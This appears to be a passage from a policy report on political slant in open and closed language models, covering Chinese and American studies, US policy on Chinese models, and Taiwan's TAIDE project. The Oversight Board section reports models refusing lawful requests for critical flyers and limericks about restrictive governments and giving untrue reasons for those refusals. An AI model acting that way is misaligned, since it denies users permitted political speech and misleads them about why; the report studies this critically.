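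In the team's comparison of nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the most pro-China answers in both languages. So the developer still affects how a model answers, even if state text pushes American and Chinese models in the same direction.

Hendrix reports that the authors suspect the pattern across countries is a by-product of how companies train models, not a direct effort at manipulation. Propaganda officials were writing for their own citizens long before language models existed. But the authors worry that governments, having learned that propaganda influences models, will now write it with models in mind.

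### Training data or the developer's choices

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) directly challenge this emphasis on training data. They tested seven small open-weight models from American, French and Chinese developers, each in a version with only pretraining and as the finished chat model. Each test described an incident between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and that country shoots it down. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries and averaged the results, so a model without a preference would score zero.

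Six of the seven pretrained versions had only weak preferences, but post-training changed that. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15, statistically no different from zero, to +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The three models from Western developers (Meta, Google and France's Mistral) all moved against China. Three of the four Chinese models moved towards it and 01.AI's Yi moved slightly away, but only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side. Six of the seven models moved in the direction that matches their developer's country, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, one time in eight. The link with the developer's country is therefore suggestive at best, though Qwen's own shift is far too large to be chance.

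Bladon and Bent don't refute the Nature paper. Their test, which has the model pick one of two letters, is narrow, and they accept that a pretrained model could carry associations that don't show up in its answers. Their results also give some evidence that training data has an effect, since all seven pretrained versions leaned a little more towards China when the incidents were in Chinese. The shift was between 0.06 and 0.81, although the readings for the Mistral and GLM versions are hard to interpret. A reasonable reading of both papers is that pretraining produces a modest lean that varies with the language, and that post-training can add a much larger one that depends on the company.

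### Flyers and limericks about ten governments

Slant in Western models can also appear as refusals, and it can protect governments that have no connection with the developer. The Oversight Board is a group of independent experts that reviews Meta's decisions about posts on its platforms. It is funded by a trust that Meta finances but doesn't control. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten commercial models from six companies in March 2026. Researchers asked the models for a flyer for a protest against a leader or institution, and for a satirical limerick about the same target. They also asked for yes-or-no opinions and for content involving violence.

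The targets came from ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers wrote in English from an Australian internet address and switched off the cloud providers' optional content filters. They counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined or wrote a flyer or limerick without any criticism.

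On average, the models refused 34% of requests for critical material about the restrictive places and 14% about the freer ones. In the Board's statistical model, which allows for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of refusal are 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places. With only ten places, the range of uncertainty is wide, from 2.8 to 27. Refusal rates also varied widely between models, as these figures for eight of them show.

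| Model | Developer | Refused, freer places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

The gap for Meta's and Google's models is about as large as for DeepSeek's, so it isn't specific to Chinese developers. It is also avoidable, because Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing. Google's two models are from the same generation, yet only one shows a gap, so a deliberate company policy of deferring to foreign governments is unlikely.

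Models often gave untrue reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and in one reply suggested that it wouldn't criticise any political leader for a protest, but it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned criminal penalties for insulting a monarch in almost all its replies about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia.

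Local law can't be the whole explanation, because Taiwan protects political speech and still had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other freer places, while Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% and 47.5% respectively. (Some labels in the Board's table of Taiwan results seem to be in the wrong order. The table gives Gemini 3 Flash a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan, but according to the text the model never refused. Swapping the DeepSeek labels with the Gemini ones, and the two OpenAI labels with each other, would make the table match the text.) The models may refuse more often on subjects that people describe as sensitive or dangerous, such as Thai royalty and the dispute over Taiwan.

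The Board warns that such refusals extend the effects of repressive laws to other countries, so that demonstrators in Brisbane might get less help with a protest against Saudi Arabia. The flyer test doesn't quite show this, because each request stated that the protest was taking place in the country concerned, and a model has some reason for caution when a flyer could send someone to prison. Liu and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when American models refused more requests set in Chinese cities. Safety is a much less convincing reason to refuse a limerick, but the models refused limericks less often than flyers.

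The opinion questions also suggest that the models were cautious about restrictive governments rather than approving of them. When the models gave a yes-or-no answer, they were less likely to recommend supporting these governments than those of freer places, but also less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against them. Of 232 answers that advised against such protests, 57% mentioned "risk" in their reasoning, compared with 12% for freer places. DeepSeek's models, however, tended to side with the Chinese authorities. V3 did so all 60 times it gave an opinion, and R1 84% of the time. R1 sided with the authorities in Turkey, another restrictive country, 2% of the time.

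### How 19 models describe 3,991 people

People rarely ask a model directly for its opinion, so Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, looked for slant in ordinary descriptions. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people from recent history, with plain requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They questioned each model in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported.

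In a new conversation, the researchers showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" (scored as 0) through "neutral" (0.5) to "very positive" (1). They also labelled each person with some of 61 political tags, for positions such as support for human rights or for nationalisation. A model's average score for everyone with a certain tag measures how favourably it describes people with that position. One weakness is that each model judged its own writing, so it might miss a slant that it shares.

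The researchers then compared the averages by region, after subtracting the general level for each tag and each region. This makes the results relative, so a region can appear critical of a group simply because its models describe that group less warmly than other regions' models do.

- Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality, minority groups and peace, and cooler towards advocates of nationalisation and Marxism.
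- Russian models rated supporters of Russia or the Soviet Union, anti-imperialists and defenders of traditional morality relatively highly.
- The four Chinese models stood out mainly for their criticism of people opposed to the People's Republic.
- The two models from Arab countries, Jais and Silma, differed most from the rest. They were relatively cool towards people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, and warmer towards supporters of centralised government.

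The regional comparison groups American and European models as "Western", so it can't show how the two differ. A separate map of all the models gives a hint, since Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, was an outlier at the progressive end when it answered in French and Spanish.

American models also differed widely from one another. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people with progressive positions on inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, Baidu's model supported Chinese positions more than Alibaba's Qwen did. Buyl and colleagues link this difference to Baidu's focus on the home market. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so how the companies compare may have changed.

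Researchers at Ghent University, including Lijffijt and De Bie (2025), asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures and recorded refusals and selective omissions. They found some censorship in models from every region, mostly tailored to the developer's domestic audience.

Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, and their title overstates their evidence. A model may resemble its creators because they chose its values, or because it learned from the same newspapers that they read. Models from different companies in one country give different answers in the same language, which suggests that developers' decisions matter. Google and xAI, for example, can draw on the same English-language web, but their models describe politicians differently.

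### Why the effect of language comes and goes

Buyl and colleagues found clear differences between languages as well as between developers, but *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) found that the language of the question made little difference. The study compared two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, with two Chinese ones, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5. The models had to agree or disagree with 281 statements from an online debating site, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned." Each statement counted towards one or more of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, a common system for comparing national cultures. Agreeing with a ban on unpaid internships, for example, counted as low acceptance of unequal power.

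On all six dimensions, the American and Chinese groups differed in the same direction as people in the two countries do in surveys. But this main comparison used only statements on which the groups disagreed, which exaggerates the distance between them. If two groups agree on 90 statements out of 100, comparing them on the other 10 will make them look like opposites. Each group was also questioned in its own country's language, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the developer from the effect of the language.

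The national pattern was weaker when Negru and colleagues used all the relevant statements. DeepSeek resembled the American models on several dimensions. On acceptance of unequal power, where a lower score means more egalitarian answers, GPT scored −0.10 in English, much closer to Qwen's −0.04 in Chinese than to Llama's −0.52 in English.

They also asked each model the same statements in both languages and found no statistically significant change for most models and dimensions. The Nature paper reported large changes from the same kind of switch. Both results can be right, because the studies asked about different things. Chinese state media cover the Party's leaders extensively and unpaid internships in general much less. This explanation is consistent with the Nature paper's control questions, which weren't about China and showed no difference between languages.

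The scoring method also affects the result. Suppose a model is asked whether a government has reduced poverty, and it agrees in both languages but praises the government more warmly in Chinese. A judge who compares the two answers will rate the Chinese one more favourable whenever it contains the warmer praise. A test that records only "agree" or "disagree" will find no difference. Comparing answers can therefore turn a slight but regular change of tone into a figure of 80 or 90%, which measures how consistent the difference is rather than its size.

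Negru and colleagues also asked the models to set out arguments for and against each statement before answering, which might make the answers in the two languages more alike. Some dimensions were measured with few statements (24 for long-term orientation), so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Bladon and Bent's results fall between the two. Five of their seven chat models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, and two were less so, with no reliable effect overall. Qwen was one of those two. Its score fell from +2.91 in English to +1.92 in Chinese, perhaps because it already favoured China so strongly.

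### What a neutral answer would be

These studies all measure slant as distance from a reference point, but they use different ones. In an invented example, a model writes an answer in Chinese about the Chinese government, and a judge gives it 0.55 on a scale from 0 (most critical) to 1 (most favourable).

| What the answer is compared with | Score of the comparison | Conclusion about the answer |
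|---|---|---|
| The same model's answer in English | 0.40 | Favours Beijing by 0.15 |
| The same model's answer about the American government | 0.65 | Harsher on Beijing by 0.10 |
| The average answer of all the models in the test | 0.55 | No slant |

The Nature paper compares answers in other languages with English ones. English is a practical baseline, but English answers also reflect their sources, including decades of American and British reporting on China. A difference between two answers therefore doesn't show which is closer to the truth. The English answer could be too harsh, or both could be wrong.

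Bladon and Bent define neutrality as giving the same verdict when the countries trade places. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) similarly swapped labels in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*. They gave models American, British, Soviet and Chinese accounts of disputed historical events and found that the models favoured particular national accounts. Simple instructions to be unbiased helped only a little, and attributing an account to a different country sometimes made the preference stronger. Swapping works well for an invented airspace incident, because the description contains all the relevant facts. It works less well for real governments, because a model should not describe a government that jails its critics in the same way as one that doesn't.

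Buyl and colleagues use an average of models as the reference point for their regional comparison, and that average shifts when models are added. Including more Russian models would make the Western ones look more liberal, even if the Western models' answers stayed the same. Negru and colleagues instead compare models with national surveys, which raises the separate problem of whether a model should share the majority's values.

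The Oversight Board's standard is international human rights law, which protects political criticism whatever the target, rather than equal treatment of governments. GPT-5.2 would pass a test of equal treatment, because it refused 23% of requests about the freer places and 24% about the restrictive ones. A model that refused every request would also pass, though it would be useless to governments' critics. By the Board's standard, GPT-5.2 still refused nearly a quarter of requests for lawful criticism.

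Buyl and colleagues conclude that neutrality is itself a cultural and ideological idea, and they decline to say which models are biased. They warn that laws requiring neutral AI are open to political abuse, because whoever enforces them must decide what counts as neutral. They prefer rules that make developers disclose their design choices and keep a few companies from dominating the market, so that people can choose among models with different outlooks. This approach is sensible for disagreements about values but helps less with documented facts.

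## The United States: promoting American open models and testing Chinese ones

On 23 July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for American open models, proposed conditions on the models federal agencies buy, and ordered tests of Chinese models for Communist Party positions. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), wrote the plan with Trump's AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, according to CSET.

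### Open models "founded on American values"

The plan, which AGORA reproduces in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), makes a mostly practical case for open models. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio argue that start-ups can use them without depending on one supplier, that businesses and agencies can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and that academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. They add that the country needs "leading open models founded on American values", and that open models "have geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research.

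This states an ideological aim more directly than anything in Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026, in which he promised to protect other countries' cultures. But the aim is the government's, not necessarily the developers'. The plan lets developers decide whether to publish weights, and an American company may do so for the same commercial reasons as Alibaba.

The plan doesn't define American values. The best clue is a separate passage on free speech, which calls for AI bought by the government to reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". The same passage directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its guide to managing AI risks, though CSET points out that the guide doesn't specifically mention misinformation. The order to test Chinese models for party talking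 points and censorship comes two items later in the same list.

A model "founded on American values" could therefore be one that helps any user criticise any government, including the American one, or one that favours American positions as Qwen favours Chinese ones. The Oversight Board's tests with flyers and limericks check for the first kind, and Bladon and Bent's tests with swapped countries check for the second. The plan orders checks for political talking points only in Chinese models, so those checks would not show which kind of model American companies are making.

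### The order on "woke AI"

On the day the plan came out, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. "Woke" is a mostly hostile label for progressive views on subjects such as race and gender. The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledges uncertainty.
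- Ideological neutrality means that a model is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order binds agencies directly and companies only through their federal contracts. If an agency cancels a contract because a model violates the principles, the company may have to pay for removing the model. The order leaves the details to the Office of Management and Budget but requires it to let companies comply by disclosing material such as system prompts and evaluations. National security systems are exempt where appropriate.

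A company can still sell private customers a model with any outlook. But the order may affect those models too, because making a separate version for the government costs money. Chinese developers that serve users at home and abroad similarly have to decide whether to make separate versions.

Defenders can argue that the government is only acting as a customer, and that any buyer may insist on accuracy. The order gives real examples of inaccuracy, such as an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders in the pictures it generated. Disclosure is also a fairly mild requirement that would help outsiders see how a company steers its model.

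The main objection is that the order's examples of dogma are all one side's ideas. Suppose an agency's chatbot summarises research on whether diversity programmes reduce discrimination. One official might call a favourable summary accurate and another dogma, and the order contains no neutral standard for deciding between them. Buyl and colleagues warned of this problem when they wrote that whoever enforces neutrality must first decide what it is.

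Nathan Lambert, who helped write the official comment on the plan from Ai2, a research institute, saw the same difficulty in the tests of Chinese models. In Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, he accepts that Chinese models often repeat simple official talking points, but calls evaluating Chinese and American values "a slippery slope" that would soon get caught up in the argument over "woke AI".

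### How the government scored DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, carried out the tests and published its first results on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

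CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. For the political part, it asked 190 open-ended questions, in English and Chinese, about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models on its own machines, so the answers reflect the weights rather than DeepSeek's online filters.

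For each question, CAISI has a list of party talking points and checks what percentage of them the answer agrees with. The score is the average of these percentages. For example, a hypothetical model answers five questions with four talking points each. Three of its answers each agree with one talking point, and the other two agree with none. Its score is (25 + 25 + 25 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 15%, although 60% of its answers agree with a party talking point.

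The score therefore isn't the share of answers that contain propaganda. It mainly measures endorsement, although CAISI calls it a measure of censorship. Under this definition, a model that refused all five questions would score zero, because it would have repeated nothing.

The fourfold difference also combines very different results for English and Chinese. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that V3.1 repeated 5% of misleading narratives in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. V3.1 therefore repeated few of the narratives in either language, but it was about twice as likely as the American models to do so in English and four to six times as likely in Chinese.

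CAISI concentrated on misleading narratives and so avoided a weakness of Ozerov's audit, in which a model can look more pro-China by mentioning a true fact that Beijing likes to publicise. But CAISI tested only for the Chinese government's narratives. The American models scored low because they seldom repeated these narratives, and the test did not measure whether they repeat the US government's.

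CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which is responsible for promoting American AI exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to the results by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This is a good reason for other testers to repeat the measurements, but it doesn't make them wrong. Independent researchers have found similar differences between languages and between Chinese and American models.

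### The political test in later reports

CAISI repeated the political test on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, this time in four languages, and found in December 2025 that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese it was about level with R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI warns against comparing these percentages with V3.1's, which were much lower, because it had added questions and talking points since September.

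The next two reports leave politics out.

| Model | Report published | Agreement with party talking points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | 5% in English, 12% in Chinese |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 7% in English, about 26% in Chinese |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Not reported |

CAISI reported only capability and cost for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier and found it cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability, cybersecurity, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards against misuse, but doesn't report whether the model would call Taiwan a province of China. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

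The Action Plan requires CAISI to publish political evaluations "as appropriate", so the omission doesn't break the instruction. CAISI may think that a model's ability to write an attack on a web browser is more urgent than its answers about Tibet. But the government's published political scores are from 2025, while the models that American companies are adopting are from 2026. The best evidence on those newer models comes from private testers such as Vals AI.

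### What Washington has paid for

The plan offers open-model developers little direct help. It proposes expanding the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers computing time, data and credits for commercial models. It also calls for a better financial market for computing, a new research strategy, and meetings to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

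Lambert explains that a start-up wanting 1,000 AI chips often has to commit for two or three years to get a low price. A market in shorter contracts would help. The research resource spreads its computing among many academics, but a leading model needs a lot of it in one place. Lambert also notes that a 2025 budget law lets companies count training costs as research spending for tax purposes, which mostly helps large companies.

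In August 2025, the National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build fully open models for scientists. The foundation's $75 million share is the clearest case of public money for an open model. The full $152 million is less than the estimated cost of training one leading open-weight model in 2026, so it can fund useful scientific models but not one that competes with Kimi K3.

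Export promotion is more ambitious but isn't specific to open models. Another order Trump signed the day the plan came out gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies propose packages of chips, models, software and applications, and agencies such as the State Department help arrange the sales. A foreign government that buys a package may well get a closed American model, which the supplier can alter or cut off.

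The administration has also favoured open models by placing fewer demands on them. In August 2026 it showed the main AI companies a framework for testing powerful models before release. The tests are voluntary and cover closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, but not American open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news report based on American press accounts. Open models could still face review later if their capabilities increase sharply.

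Two weeks later, OSTP published a strategy naming 15 technologies critical to national security. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights or open-source software in the strategy's 24 pages. The list isn't meant to be complete, and OSTP still had to produce a separate plan for AI. Still, the omission is consistent with the government praising open models more than it funds them.

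### The American models

American open-weight models in late 2026 include Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron, Reflection AI's Beam, Thinking Machines' Inkling, Amazon's Ergo and Ai2's OLMo. There is no public evidence that their developers trained any of them towards a stated set of national values. Perplexity's R1 1776, despite its patriotic name, is a retrained Chinese model.

American models don't necessarily have the outlook that the plan describes. In the Oversight Board's tests, Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick was about as reluctant as DeepSeek's models to criticise restrictive governments, and Waight and colleagues found that American models also favour Beijing more when used in Chinese. If "American values" means speaking freely about any government, developers would have to train and test models for that.

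American open models can be popular. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's first-month downloads on Hugging Face were 10% of R1's and less than 5% of gpt-oss's. By these figures, OpenAI's gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. Chinese developers' lead in total downloads therefore can't be due to a general reluctance to use American open models. American companies have released fewer open models, and their best have recently been weaker than the best Chinese ones.

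### After Kimi K3

In April 2026, Kratsios accused China of copying American models on an "industrial scale" through distillation. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within days Axios reported that officials were looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises the Axios report, mentions official cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchasing as possible measures. In 2025, the Commerce Department had also considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively have cut Americans off from the laboratories' technology unless they had a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation.

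American companies responded on 24 July with an open letter urging policymakers to build a "strong, open ecosystem" and avoid "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). The companies acknowledged that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders against AI-assisted cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They also asked lawmakers to distinguish ordinary distillation, which many developers use, from unlawful copying.

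Most of the prominent signatories had something to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft rents out computers to run them, and Meta publishes its own. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 initial signatories and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. OpenAI signed soon afterwards, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) gives a total of 32 signatories. OpenAI mainly sells closed models, so a company's market position doesn't fully predict its view of the letter.

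By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese laboratory on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic had meanwhile taken its own measures against distillation, including one that stops users from editing the record of a conversation. This makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning and train another model on it.

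In November, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, described a milder plan. The Treasury and OSTP had discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage the practice without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

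Companies use Chinese models in different ways. Airbnb runs a customer service agent on Qwen, but says that most of its AI activity uses American models and that American providers host the Chinese ones. DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. Anysphere built the model behind its programming tool Cursor on a version of Kimi. The news and information company Thomson Reuters uses a Qwen model that it says it "substantially retrained" for safety, accuracy and neutrality. A US government website also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

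A notice that a company "uses Chinese AI" would treat all of these alike. An Airbnb guest would learn something true but probably unimportant, since few guests ask a booking assistant about Taiwan. A reader of legal or political news would find it useful to know what the model does, whether anyone has retrained it and how it performed in tests afterwards. A website notice could include those facts, but the reported plan only requires companies to disclose that they use Chinese AI.

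On 20 November, two senior House Republicans, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, asked Trump to give American companies that build open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Agency purchases would give the companies revenue and, the two argue, make private customers more confident. Both proposals remain requests. They came hours after Trump returned from talks with Xi in Shenzhen, where he took a warm tone towards China.

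### Restriction or competition

On the same day, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models by the committees that Garbarino and Moolenaar chair. In the foreword, the two chairmen compare the models to telephone equipment from Huawei, as Sharma does, and from ZTE, another Chinese supplier. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Garbarino and Moolenaar fear that Chinese models will also become part of American products and infrastructure before the government reacts.

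A model is usually much easier to replace than a telephone network, so the comparison probably overstates the harm of waiting. It is more convincing about how hard it is to find what needs replacing. An engineer can see a Huawei antenna on a mast, but people using a programming tool may not know that it contains a Kimi-based model. The committees found that much of the American economy's use of Chinese models is hard to track, which is a reasonable argument for some kind of disclosure.

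The committees also describe open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make other countries dependent. The state does provide this support, but the laboratories also have commercial reasons to release their models openly, and Beijing has proposed export licences. Both facts count against the idea that dependence abroad is the main aim.

Political slant played a larger part in the case against DeepSeek in 2025 than it does in the current argument, which is mostly about dependence, distillation and security. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, accused the model of covertly censoring and manipulating information as Chinese law requires, and the app of sending users' data to China. Only the first accusation applies to a copy that an American company runs on its own computers. None of the five main findings of the 2026 report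 is specifically about party narratives. The closest is a warning that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests miss.

This shift makes sense if the aim is to protect American business, because a slanted account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown does little harm in a tool that writes code. It makes less sense for hidden effects, such as the slant Leybovich found in decision models built on Qwen. Testing for that slant would cost much less than a ban, and CAISI already has the staff and computers to do it.

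A good argument for competing with Chinese open models instead of banning them is that a ban would not affect copies outside American jurisdiction. A developer in Jakarta could keep using Qwen, and might have more reason to if American companies lost access to Chinese open models and built fewer tools to share as a result. If Washington wants people abroad to use models with a different outlook, it needs American open models that are good and cheap enough for them to choose. Lambert wants American developers to compete "on merits of the technology being better at useful tasks", not through political games.

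The two approaches are compatible, and the House committees recommend parts of both. Their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative", and later ones propose tracking Chinese models, sharing information about threats and punishing illicit distillation. Building American alternatives is the more expensive part. Federal computing time could make up for some of the money that American companies lose by publishing their weights, just as provincial vouchers lower the cost of training for Chinese laboratories. It would also give officials a say in which models get built, and they could attach conditions about American values, which the Action Plan has not yet defined.

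## Taiwan: a government model meant to counter Chinese bias

Taiwan's government began funding an open-weight model in 2023, partly so that people could get answers that don't reflect a mainland Chinese point of view. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a cabinet-level research body, started the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE) that April. Academics and two government research centres have since adapted a series of American models with Taiwanese text.

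### Why the council wanted its own model

The idea came from Lee Yuh-Jye, a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Lee noticed that it answered Mandarin questions in a very "Chinese" way, and he wanted to prevent an "invasion" by AI that China had made or influenced, according to Domino Theory's *Is sovereign AI anti-democratic or the key to securing Taiwan's democracy*.

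People in Taiwan write Chinese in traditional characters and people on the mainland in simplified ones, and models have far more simplified text to learn from. Chang Chau-lyan heads the National Center for High-performance Computing (NCHC), which supplies TAIDE's computers. In Taiwan Panorama's *TAIDE* (2026), he estimates that 90% of the Chinese text in the leading foreign models' training data comes from China. Outsiders can't check that figure, but it is plausible, since the mainland has about 60 times Taiwan's population.

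Officials and commentators worried about both the vocabulary and the political positions in AI models. Taiwan and China use different words for many ordinary things, such as a video, and a 2024 commentary in the Taipei Times warned that mainland wording could gradually change how Taiwanese people speak and eventually what they think. On political positions, the council said TAIDE would address the "information bias" in international models and take Taiwanese values into account, according to the Taipei Times' *NSTC releases new AI language model*.

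In October 2023, researchers at Academia Sinica released a trial chatbot called CKIP-Llama-2-7b, which was separate from TAIDE. When asked who "our country's leader" was, it named Xi Jinping, and it gave the national day as 1 October, which is the mainland's. The academy quickly took it offline. Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024) reports that a researcher had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on simplified Chinese data converted into traditional characters. The conversion changed only the script, so "our country" in the data presumably still meant the People's Republic. The base model was American, which suggests that a fairly small amount of later training was enough to cause the problem.

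Lee argued that a democracy that can't ban TikTok won't be able to ban Baidu's Ernie Bot either, so it should at least offer people a choice. This argument depends on ordinary people using the model, but Chang told Taiwan Panorama that nobody intended TAIDE to be a Taiwanese ChatGPT. He described it as a model for five office tasks: writing emails, writing articles, summarising, translating Chinese into English, and translating English into Chinese.

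### Building on Llama

Lee said his team had 72 Nvidia H100 chips, whereas Meta had used 24,000 to train Llama 3 (AI Taiwan, *Applications of Taiwan's new AI dialogue engine highlighted*). The team therefore adapted existing models. The first public version started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and TAIDE's model card describes how the team adapted it.

Building TAIDE on an American base model avoids the refusals and official positions that Chinese laboratories train into their models. But TAIDE also keeps whatever Meta's model had already learned, which the Taiwanese team couldn't inspect or remove. This was probably a small problem with Llama 2, because its training text included little or no Chinese state media. It could be a larger one with the newer base models TAIDE now uses, since Waight and colleagues found that current models still favour Beijing more in Chinese than in English.

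Llama 2's token vocabulary included few Chinese characters, so the model had to assemble the rest from smaller pieces. The team added 24,720 characters and words, using education ministry dictionaries and more than 5 million sentences from news, Wikipedia and the web. The larger vocabulary makes the model faster in traditional Chinese and lets it handle longer texts, but does not by itself change the model's account of Taiwan's status.

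**Continued pretraining.** The team then trained the model on about 140 gigabytes of text, including 41.44 billion tokens in traditional Chinese. The Chinese text included:

- 30 years of articles from the Central News Agency, Taiwan's national news agency
- civil court rulings, laws and the official record of the legislature
- magazines, school curriculum guidelines, dictionaries and local tourism websites.

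The developers negotiated with agencies and private publishers for the right to use such material. Training took 1,532 hours of H100 time, or about 21 hours if all 72 chips ran at once.

Continued pretraining can teach a model who Taiwan's president is and which word Taiwanese people use for a video. It can probably shift political answers too. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, training on state-scripted news made Llama 2's answers more favourable to Beijing, and Taiwanese news could plausibly have the opposite effect. But new text doesn't delete old associations, and it reflects the viewpoints of its sources. Government departments, for example, describe their own work favourably, though the legislature's record at least contains the arguments of rival parties.

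Finally, in post-training, the team trained the model on 128,000 pairs of questions and answers about subjects such as general knowledge, programming and "Taiwanese values", which the model card doesn't define. If post-training matters as much as Bladon and Bent's results suggest, these pairs may have affected answers about Taiwan more than the 140 gigabytes did. The team generated the pairs with Llama 2 models it had trained, so some of Llama's tendencies could have returned at this stage. The team promised to publish the pairs, but in 2026 TAIDE's Hugging Face page listed only two datasets, of 500 and 140 items.

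The team also released a compressed version. As with R1 1776, a test of the full model wouldn't settle how the compressed one behaves.

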